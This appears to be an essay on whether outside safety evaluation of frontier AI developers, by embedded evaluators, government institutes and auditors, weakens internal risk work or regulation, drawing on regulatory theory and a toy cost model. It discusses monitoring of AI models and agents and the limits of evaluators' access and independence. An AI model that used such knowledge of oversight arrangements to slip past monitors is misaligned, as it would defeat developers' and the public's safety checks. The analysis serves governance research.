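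OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of models during training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. If an employee not on an approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

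The nonprofit laboratory Transluce published its conditions in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

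It is less clear who inside each company has to act on the findings. At OpenAI, Transluce takes disputes about access or redactions to a contact person, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which has authority over the company, will also receive the full findings. But the published terms do not name anyone who must respond to each finding or fix the fault by a certain date.

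When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, a consulting firm, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that its models' safety "remains our responsibility". This wording makes the whole company responsible but no named executive. Charnock and colleagues want developers to go further and publish a reply to each assessment, listing which recommendations they accept and how they plan to carry them out, followed by progress reports. Outsiders could then see whether the company had taken responsibility for acting on the findings.

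### Repairs and total effort

A repaired fault shows that the developer used a finding, but a developer can easily fix faults without doing more risk work overall.

Suppose a safeguards team spends 100 hours a month looking for weaknesses. An outside tester sends it three reports, and the team spends 30 hours on repairs. If the team keeps up its own search, internal effort rises to 130 hours. If it takes the 30 hours out of the search, effort doesn't change. If it halves the search because the outsiders are searching too, effort falls to 80 hours, even though the team fixed every reported fault. A blog post about the three repairs would read the same in each case. Readers would need the team's total hours to tell the cases apart, and the accounts of these tests don't include them.

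Safety could still improve in the last case, because outsiders sometimes find what staff were unlikely to find, as METR may have done in its pilot at Anthropic. But the improvement would come from the added outside work, so it would be wrong to claim that external testing strengthens internal work.

Hosting evaluators also takes time. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded assessments may slow or displace other work, since engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers have to set them up and support them. They expect the benefits to outweigh this disruption. But if the engineers who answer an evaluator's questions would otherwise be improving the monitoring, internal risk work could fall even if everyone involved remains as conscientious as before.

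The argument about cost depends on the terms of the assessment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible because publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers, but it also means the company can usually say it has dealt with a fault by the time the public hears of it. These terms give a developer a strong reason to fix faults quickly and a weaker reason to find them before the evaluators arrive.

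There is even less evidence that outside findings help risk staff win arguments. In none of the cases above did an internal team get a launch delayed because an outsider agreed with it. Such arguments happen in private, so they could occur without appearing in the published record. OpenAI's terms could make them rarer, because an employee with a worry may hesitate to approach an evaluator who has to involve the company before they can talk properly. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

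Supplementation is the function most likely to crowd out internal work, because the outsider does the developer's own job. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an advantage that developers can bring in specialists "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". For some work this is harmless, because there was never an internal team to shrink. A developer may have no lawful access to the classified information that a government tester uses, and it would be wasteful for every company to employ its own experts on each dangerous pathogen.

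The danger of crowding out internal work is greater where the developer could do that work itself. Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may strengthen internal work by teaching OpenAI's staff techniques that they keep using. But OpenAI might also decide that it needs fewer specialists of its own, and then have nobody able to run the analysis or notice a mistake in it once Goodfire has left.

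## The case that voluntary testing displaces regulation, not internal work

Some critics think outside testing is too weak to make developers work either more or less on risk. A company that can ignore a bad result has little reason to rely on the tester or fear it. They believe testing instead crowds out laws that would oblige developers to act on what testers find.

### The argument against voluntary evaluations

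People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have made this argument most fully. They start with the evaluator Apollo Research's published account of how its work should reduce risk, which assumes that regulation will require both independent audits and action after a worrying result. Without the second requirement, a tester who finds a dangerous ability can only report it and hope that someone acts. The campaigners know of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a developer to withhold, delay or restrict a model.

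They add that evaluations use up the people and money that a campaign for such rules would need. Engineers who fear a catastrophe take jobs at testing organisations, and donors who share that fear fund these organisations. The staff depend on developers for access to models, which gives them a reason to stay out of public fights over regulation. The campaigners say insiders have told them privately that openly criticising a company would end that access.

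The campaigners also object that voluntary testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They think that if experts disagree about whether a line of research could kill everyone, the company should have to show that it is safe before continuing. Under voluntary testing, a developer may release its model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. A few weeks of testing can't settle whether a model is dangerous, and AISI has said that its tests don't certify safety. A report that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may even do harm if it leaves politicians less worried about the next model.

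Nobody seems to have measured how much campaigning the growth of testing has displaced. Some of the people who test models would be poor lobbyists, and others might have gone to work for the developers instead. The claim about politicians is easier to check, because ministers give reasons for not legislating. Narayan implied in August 2026 that voluntary testing was one reason to wait, saying that Britain would consider regulation if such testing no longer protected the public. But the government also had other reasons, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law would be hard to enforce against them.

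### Whether the evaluators are independent

Voluntary testing could hold back regulation more easily if politicians took it for something like official supervision. Dario Amodei encouraged that comparison in September 2026, when he promised to host embedded evaluators at Anthropic and cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside employees, as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government and has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

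Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research that would otherwise be expensive. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

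The criticism of METR's funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, used to fund the group that METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that RAND was expected to pass the money to METR, but admits there is no proof.

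Some of METR's published terms support the complaint about dependence. In September METR (2026) released a summary of its pre-launch test of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment rested mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If Anthropic had left something important out of its answers, METR would have had few ways to notice.

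However, METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted METR's companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

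An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either of these reviews. METR may still avoid some questions or soften some wording to keep its access, because outsiders can't see criticism that an evaluator decided not to make. The reviews also show the weakness that most concerns the critics, which is that METR could say Anthropic might have crossed a threshold but could not make the company act.

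METR has at times claimed less for its role than its admirers have. After early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, it denied that it had audited either model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying it had not intended to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work has since grown a great deal without any increase in its legal authority.

### Objections to OpenAI's programme

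Critics of the OpenAI programme that began in November 2026 mostly complained that evaluators would see too little. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Von Arx thought this a serious loss because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but wrote that the terms fell well short of the access Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

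This is the critics' best example of the weakness of voluntary arrangements. The head of OpenAI made a public promise, the company delivered narrower access two months later, and no one could hold it to the original terms. OpenAI may still widen the access, as it says it expects to.

Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the programme's assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that its client might buy has a financial interest that no bank supervisor could have.

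Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to work with them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that dismissals like theirs left colleagues afraid and weakened accountability to third parties. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information and denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what is allowed will probably tell evaluators less.

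### Political control of government testers

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they answer to politicians. CAISI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

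The headline of the Associated Press story on the centre's informal reporting to the White House, which also appeared as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), mentioned concerns about independence. Those concerns are understandable, because the White House wants American AI companies to succeed and had just signed an accord with them, so it might prefer that a damaging result stay private. Since the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders could not tell if that happened. But a tester close to the president's staff might find it easier to get a serious warning heard. When *The Information* asked about the move, a White House official mentioned coordination problems.

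Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how the White House asked frontier developers that autumn to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Parliament and the British government had not changed their position on testing, but British law gave AISI no right to insist on access.

### What the Commons committee concluded

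By then several British politicians had begun to doubt that voluntary testing was enough. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she questioned whether Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could chair a public research agency while lobbying for Anthropic. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

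Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable and wanted the government to protect both its staff and the cooperation it relies on. But it pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee three things:

- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
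- action when the government's assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's

AISI's loss of access that autumn is an example of the first, and the launch a peer complained about in the Lords in June is an example of the last.

The committee listed ten gaps in British law. Some concern outside oversight, such as the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of any power to restrict or halt a release. Others concern work inside the company, where controls on how developers train, contain and use models before release are weak, developers don't have to produce evidence of safety beforehand, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee also found that nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable. Without such a definition, a tester can report what a model does but has no agreed basis for calling it too dangerous.

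The committee thought the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It also thought the country might need five approaches at once, including targeted regulation, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty is close to the general duty Robens wanted for employers, but the committee's reasoning was the opposite of Robens's, because it thought the inspectors of AI had too little power.

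The report supports the critics' claim that testing without law is inadequate more strongly than the claim that testing prevents law. The committee treats AISI as an asset for a future system, and still asked for binding rules after three years of voluntary testing.

### How testing has helped lawmakers

Defenders of evaluations reply that testing has to exist before regulation can work, because a legislature can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. If competent evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make their work compulsory and attach consequences to the results. Some defenders compare AI with medicines. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the United States required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before selling it, which it could do partly because earlier laws had already built up a regulator.

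They also point out that regulation has grown alongside testing. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Texas have passed AI laws, and Illinois now requires audits. The campaigners' claim that there are no rules to act on therefore seems too sweeping, although an audit requirement does not oblige developers to hold back a dangerous model.

Lawmakers have used what testers told them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which AISI gave evidence with senior officials. The committee had already heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and had then questioned representatives of four developers about how they work with AISI. In the United States, NPR connected METR's November report on Anthropic with calls to regulate AI that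 builds more powerful AI, including one from Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored the state's AI safety law.

It is hard to say how much of this the testers caused. The summer's break-ins and the warnings of former employees would probably have led to hearings anyway, and Onwurah's letter cites the Hugging Face incident rather than any evaluation. Still, Britain has the better-funded government tester of the two countries and has relied on it longer, and a parliamentary committee there has asked for powers over developers. That would be surprising if testing had made politicians complacent.

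### What a check that firms can ignore does to internal effort

An outside test would lead a developer to reduce its own effort only if the developer expected the tester to catch what its staff missed, or expected a good result to protect it from blame. It would be unwise to rely on a short test run on the developer's terms to catch those faults, and a good result offers little protection when there is no legal standard to pass. Managers also have less reason to spend money on finding faults before the tester does if no one can delay the launch or impose a fine. On this view, internal effort should have changed little as voluntary testing grew, and should change much more once a law attaches consequences to the results.

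OpenAI and Anthropic both fixed problems after government tests, so the view goes too far if it means that developers ignore outside findings altogether. But making those fixes was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a launch, so they reveal little about how a developer would respond to a finding that warranted a long delay.

A test also doesn't need legal force to make people careless. The apathy Robens described depended on what managers believed about inspectors, whose visits were rare and fines were tiny. An executive who thinks of METR as something like a bank supervisor might relax even though METR has none of a supervisor's powers.

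If the critics are right about regulation, voluntary testing could also weaken internal ownership of risk indirectly. Suppose Parliament would have imposed a duty to prevent harm in 2025, but ministers put it off because AISI's tests seemed to be enough. Developers would then have done less risk work than the law would have required, even if they never cut a budget or dropped a test. Their records would show no decline, because they would never have started the additional work.

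## The case that the design of the outside check decides

A legislature that requires outside checks has to decide whether the outsiders will test each model or examine how the developer finds and controls its models' risks. Several writers on regulation have argued for examining a firm's own controls, partly because they thought inspecting products let firms leave the hard questions to the government.

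If a government institute tests a model for hacking skills, the developer can skip its own test and still have a result. If the institute instead asks to see the developer's tests and how managers responded to the results, a developer that has run no tests has nothing to show. On this view, outside testing of models can substitute for internal testing, but outside checks on risk management require the developer to have done internal work.

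### Enforced self-regulation

The criminologist Braithwaite (1982) set out the best-known version of this idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation*. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies and took many of his examples from the drug industry.

British factory inspectors had complained that employers relied on them, and some of the executives admitted that this crowding out happened in their own firms. One Australian said that if the company fudged a research result, "it's the job of the Health Department to find that out". An American said that colleagues who could not agree whether a drug was safe sometimes avoided the decision by "putting it to the FDA and letting them decide for us", meaning the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses US medicines.

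Braithwaite does not report how many executives talked this way, so the quotations show that the attitude existed but not that it was common. The American executive described a company that had handed over a decision, not one that had stopped testing. The FDA could also approve or refuse a drug, which gave the company an official answer to rely on, while the British and American government bodies that test AI models give no such answer.

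Braithwaite also thought companies were often better at inspecting themselves than governments were. At one Australian drug plant, a single government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. The parent company sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. Company inspectors could also set traps, such as slipping weak samples into a batch to see whether the laboratory would notice. But a company left to itself tends to ignore its inspectors when their advice is expensive. Braithwaite therefore wanted the government to make companies inspect themselves and to make it hard for managers to overrule the inspectors:

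1. The government requires each company to write rules for its own risks.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the rules must meet minimum standards set by the legislature.
3. The company sets up and pays for an independent compliance group, which enforces the rules.
4. Government inspectors audit the compliance group. They check that it is independent and tough, and make occasional inspections of their own.
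5. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
6. Breaking the company's approved rules is an offence.

Suppose a frontier developer's rules forbid it to release a model whose safeguards fail a certain biology test. A model's safeguards fail, and an executive wants to launch it anyway. Under the present British arrangement, AISI might find the weakness through its own testing and tell the company. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the regulator might never examine the model, but the head of the company's risk team would have to report the executive's decision to the regulator, and the launch would be illegal.

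The scheme also addresses the worry that nobody in the company will be responsible. Braithwaite concluded that drug companies kept two kinds of records, one that showed managers who was to blame for a mistake and another that hid this from outsiders. Under ordinary inspection, a company has good reason to blur responsibility because a clear record helps prosecutors. Braithwaite wanted regulators to look hardest at companies that could not show they had disciplined anyone, which would make a clear record an advantage.

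### Precedents and weaknesses

Parts of the scheme already existed in American coal mining, where mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof and the mine safety agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules of this kind.

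The mines also show how such a system can become routine. Companies produced about 90% of dust control plans by filling in a questionnaire from the agency. Braithwaite took this as a sign that approval need not cost much. But a company that fills in a standard form may not have thought much about dust, and the scheme was meant partly to make companies think about their own risks.

From 1978, American rules required each drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that reported problems to management. The industry argued that if the FDA could read these reports, the unit would write them to make the company look good. The FDA agreed not to ask for them in routine inspections. Braithwaite proposed, as a compromise, keeping the reports confidential as long as managers acted on them. AI developers face the same problem, because a safety team may write down fewer doubts if it expects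 outsiders to read them all.

Braithwaite conceded two weaknesses that he could not remove. Companies would try to write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law, and he admitted that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this except that companies also evade rules that governments write. Managers could also punish a compliance group in small ways, such as by cutting its budget or refusing its travel requests, though he said he had seen tough compliance groups win arguments against managers who put profit first. He still wanted governments to keep some direct inspection of even the largest companies, so the scheme was always meant to include outsiders who look at the product.

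### The threat behind self-regulation

A revised version of the proposal became a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ayres and Braithwaite. They arranged regulatory strategies in a pyramid and advised governments to begin at the bottom, with voluntary self-regulation. If an industry abuses that freedom, the government moves up to enforced self-regulation. The next level is ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top level is rules with automatic punishment. Companies have a reason to make the lower levels work because they know the government can move up.

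Checking only how a firm manages risk works only if the regulator can threaten something more severe when the firm manages it badly. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a group of Australian agencies that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. They admit that their data on 96 agencies could not show whether this group achieved more than the others. AISI also prefers cooperation, but it has no stronger power in reserve.

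The book also has evidence that staff use outsiders to win arguments inside a firm, though nobody has documented this in a decision to delay an AI launch. Braithwaite often saw safety directors at coal mines and directors of nursing at care homes take an inspector aside and point out a problem that head office had called too expensive to fix. They explained that if the inspector would "insist that they fix it, they'll spend the money". One administrator said that without inspectors the staff would have no power with the owner. In these cases the outsider strengthened employees who already wanted to reduce the risk, because the inspector could insist on the fix.

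Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, looked at the same problem from inside the company. Her book *The Open Corporation* (2002) calls for "meta-regulation", in which the law regulates how companies regulate themselves. Companies would have to evaluate their own systems and report the results, so that regulators could judge whether workplaces had in fact become safer or the environment cleaner. A detailed compliance manual would not be enough if accidents continued.

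*From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker 2021), a later summary of the book, describes three stages a company has to go through. Its leaders first commit to regulating the company, it then acquires the necessary skills, and finally it makes the purpose of that regulation part of its ordinary decisions. Outsiders have to press the company to continue at each stage. Parker wanted staff such as environmental managers and in-house lawyers to bring public concerns into the company, and unions, campaigners and other citizens to be able to challenge its decisions.

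Parker complains that regulators have often adopted a much narrower version, in which a large company submits its risk plans and the regulator merely manages the company's risk management. The same could easily happen in frontier AI, where a developer and a small evaluator may agree on a technical account of acceptable risk without consulting anyone who would suffer if they were wrong.

### When a regulator should check the planning

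*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a government can intervene. It can tell a firm what equipment or methods to use, limit the harm the firm causes, or require the firm to study its risks and plan how to reduce them. The paper calls the third approach management-based regulation and asks when governments should use it. This approach includes Braithwaite's scheme, as well as laws under which no regulator approves the plan.

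Limiting harm directly works well if the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, and prescribing equipment works well if firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for regulating management is strongest when neither condition holds, because the firm then knows much more than the government about what would reduce the danger. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. There are only a few developers and they build similar models, but their methods change within months, and nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

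Food safety shows what the change involves. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal most microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry firms to review each step of production and identify the points where they could control contamination. For each point, a firm sets a limit, decides how to monitor it and plans what to do if it is breached. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take samples, and the law still requires them to inspect carcasses. The new system gave firms more work without removing the outside check on the product.

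Management-based rules depend on firms having a reason to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm forced to study its operations may discover changes that both save money and reduce harm, such as using less of an expensive chemical. They add that other improvements benefit only the public, and the law may have to require those. A frontier developer's most important findings are probably of the second kind. If its analysis shows that a model needs three more months of work, the company loses three months of sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk.

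### Evidence from factories and banks

Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that relatively few empirical studies had examined management-based strategies. The most encouraging results come from laws on toxic chemicals. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of these chemicals to track where they go and write a plan for using less. A planner authorised by the state must certify the plan, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that the factory doesn't have to carry it out and that the public can't see it.

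Lori Bennear evaluated 14 state programmes of this kind, including the one in Massachusetts, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). She compared changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by roughly 30% more where planning was compulsory, and plants there were also more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place. The effect on releases lasted about six years after a state adopted its law.

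This is good evidence that an outside demand for internal planning can increase internal work. However, the plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution. The limited duration of the effect is consistent with plants making the cheap improvements first. Bennear also compared having planning laws only with not having them, so the comparison can't show whether product inspections would have made the same plants less careful.

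In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had publicly committed to finding and disclosing their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were less likely to improve after committing.

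These results count against a simple version of the design argument, because self-regulation worked best alongside heavy conventional inspection. They also count against Robens, who expected close inspection to weaken a firm's own efforts. But companies chose whether to make these commitments, and those that made them without a threat may already have been more conscientious.

The American legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec is much more sceptical. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that courts and regulators often reward companies for having codes of conduct, training and compliance departments, despite little evidence that these prevent misconduct. A company can therefore buy the appearance of self-control, which may cost less than changing how it makes money. Krawiec reviewed other people's research and did not measure how many programmes are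 cosmetic. Her argument still points to a danger in checking management, because an outsider can verify that a committee exists much more easily than that anyone listens to it.

Banks provide the most worrying example. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, once the supervisor had approved them. These estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold against its loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under a bank's own models with loans at the same bank that were still under the standard rules.

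The approved models systematically understated risk. Actual default rates were about 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted, and the understatement was greater at banks that gained more from it. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that their loan officers knew the true risk. Building the models took a great deal of effort, so the new rules had not made the banks do less risk work, but some of that effort went into lowering the capital requirement.

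The contrast with the chemical plants suggests that a firm's assessment becomes less reliable when more depends on it. A Massachusetts factory gained little by writing a misleading plan, because nobody would punish it for an honest one, whereas a German bank saved capital every time its model rated a loan as safe. Frontier developers are more like the bank, since under many safety frameworks a developer's own tests decide whether it must add expensive safeguards.

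The comparison with banks is imperfect. Banks make thousands of loans, and some borrowers default every year, so researchers could eventually compare the banks' estimates with what happened. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so it would be harder to detect that a developer had understated its risk. That is a reason for outsiders to repeat some of the developer's tests as well as read its argument, even though advocates of meta-regulation expected checks like repeated testing to weaken internal work.

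### How AI laws divide the work

The EU and two American states have adopted rules that mostly leave risk management to the developer and give outsiders different roles in checking it.

| Rules | What the developer does itself | Who is responsible inside the company | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Writes a safety framework, assesses and reduces severe risks, and decides whether what remains is acceptable | Senior managers for the risks, with oversight and assurance at board level | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions; the EU's AI Office receives reports |
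| California's SB 53 | Publishes and follows a framework, and reports on its risk assessments and serious incidents | The company decides and describes its internal governance | The state receives reports and can sue; outside testing is optional |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Publishes a framework, including how it uses third parties | The framework and audit duties fall on the company | An independent auditor checks compliance every year |

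Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code's eighth commitment resembles the three lines model. The developer has to say who manages severe risks, who supports and monitors those managers, who oversees the whole system, and who checks that it works. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) stress in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the results of those checks must reach the board or an equivalent body.

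The code also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched in good time and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible rule against crowding out, because it requires the developer to be more cautious when an outside test is missing.

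California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on what companies write about themselves. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, including risks from its own use of models, and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to hire any. If the company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

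*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the thinking behind this law. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design the risk work and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report presents SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws.

Like Braithwaite's scheme, SB 53 makes a company's own rules legally binding, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve them. A developer can therefore comply with a weak framework, and the less it promises, the less risk it runs of breaking the law. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Braithwaite also wanted to require the head of compliance to report when managers overruled the compliance group. Under SB 53, an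 employee who sees this happen has to decide whether to risk reporting it.

Illinois has a similar framework requirement and adds a yearly independent audit. The audit could encourage internal work, because an auditor who asks for evidence gives the company a reason to produce it. But the audit covers compliance with the law, so a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass.

None of these arrangements makes an outside evaluator responsible for deciding for the company whether a model is safe to release. This should make it harder for an executive to do what the American drug company did with the FDA. The EU code is clearest about who inside the company should answer for the decision. The American laws focus more on publication and penalties for the company, which leaves managers more room to disagree later about whose decision it was.

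### Internal audit at AI developers

A developer could use some of the same ideas without waiting for a law. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposed that each developer set up the third of the three lines, an internal audit team that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. The auditors might ask whether the safety team's tests could have found the danger they were meant to find, and whether executives received the results before approving a release.

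Schuett expects this to help mainly because auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He cites research in other industries that links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those links don't prove that the auditors caused the improvement, since a company that takes risk seriously is more likely to have good auditors in the first place.

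Internal auditors could also make outside findings more useful. Schuett recommends that companies coordinate internal and external checks to avoid duplicated work and gaps. For example, an outside evaluator might find that a developer's monitoring misses one channel used by its AI agents. After engineers fix that gap, the auditors could check the fix, look for the same weakness elsewhere and ask why the company's own staff had missed it. They could also tell the board which parts of the monitoring the evaluator never examined, so that directors do not mistake a narrow test for a review of the whole system.

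An internal auditor could also track the hours spent on testing and the number of faults that staff found before outsiders did, and check whether either figure fell after an outside evaluator arrived. The companies' accounts of their repairs leave all of this out. The board could then see crowding out as it happened, if the auditors were willing to report it.

Gomez and her co-authors worked out how such a team might operate. They compared three kinds of audit: audits of the model, audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and audits of governance, such as who can stop a release. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date. Audits of systems and governance last longer because those arrangements change more slowly. Gomez and her co-authors found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was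 checking the whole organisation in this way.

They also consider how often to audit. They cite an estimate that major model releases came about every 110 days, so a team that audited yearly could miss two or three releases between audits. They suggest checking fast-changing parts of the company more often than its governance. But frequent audits take time from the people who build and test the models, whose own risk work the auditors are supposed to protect.

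A developer could employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole job, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can control which of them see the most sensitive material. This arrangement also suits internal ownership of risk, because someone on the company's staff can still judge whether the audit was done well.

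Internal audit has the same basic weakness as Braithwaite's compliance group. Schuett warns that senior managers may capture it, and that it works only if its auditors can recognise poor practice. Reporting to the board helps if the directors are independent and willing to delay a profitable launch. If they are not, the auditors can establish who accepted a risk, but they still need someone with the authority to refuse it.

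## Does a second checker make the first one try less?

Advocates of checking a firm's own controls assume that its effort depends on the consequences it faces when outsiders find a problem. A simple calculation shows how the same outside tester could make a developer either more careful or less careful. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them at an AI company.

### One developer, one tester, one flaw

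Suppose a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. The developer looks for it first and finds it with probability p. The search costs kp²/2, which rises with p and with k, the difficulty of finding flaws. If the developer misses the flaw, an outside tester finds it with probability q. If both miss it, the model is released with the flaw, which costs the developer L in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs.

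Assume for now that an outside finding costs the developer nothing. Its expected cost is then

kp²/2 + (1 − p)(1 − q)L

The first part is the cost of searching, and the second is the loss from an escaped flaw multiplied by the chance that both checkers miss it. The developer searches until a little more effort would cost as much as it saves. That happens when kp equals (1 − q)L, so the developer chooses p = L(1 − q)/k.

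Suppose L/k is 0.8. With no outside tester, q is zero, the developer finds 80% of flaws and 20% escape. Now suppose a tester catches half of whatever the developer misses. Half of the developer's misses then do it no harm, so it cuts p to 0.4. It misses 60% of flaws and the tester misses half of those, so 30% escape, more than when the developer checked alone. The developer is still better off, because it spends only a quarter as much on searching.

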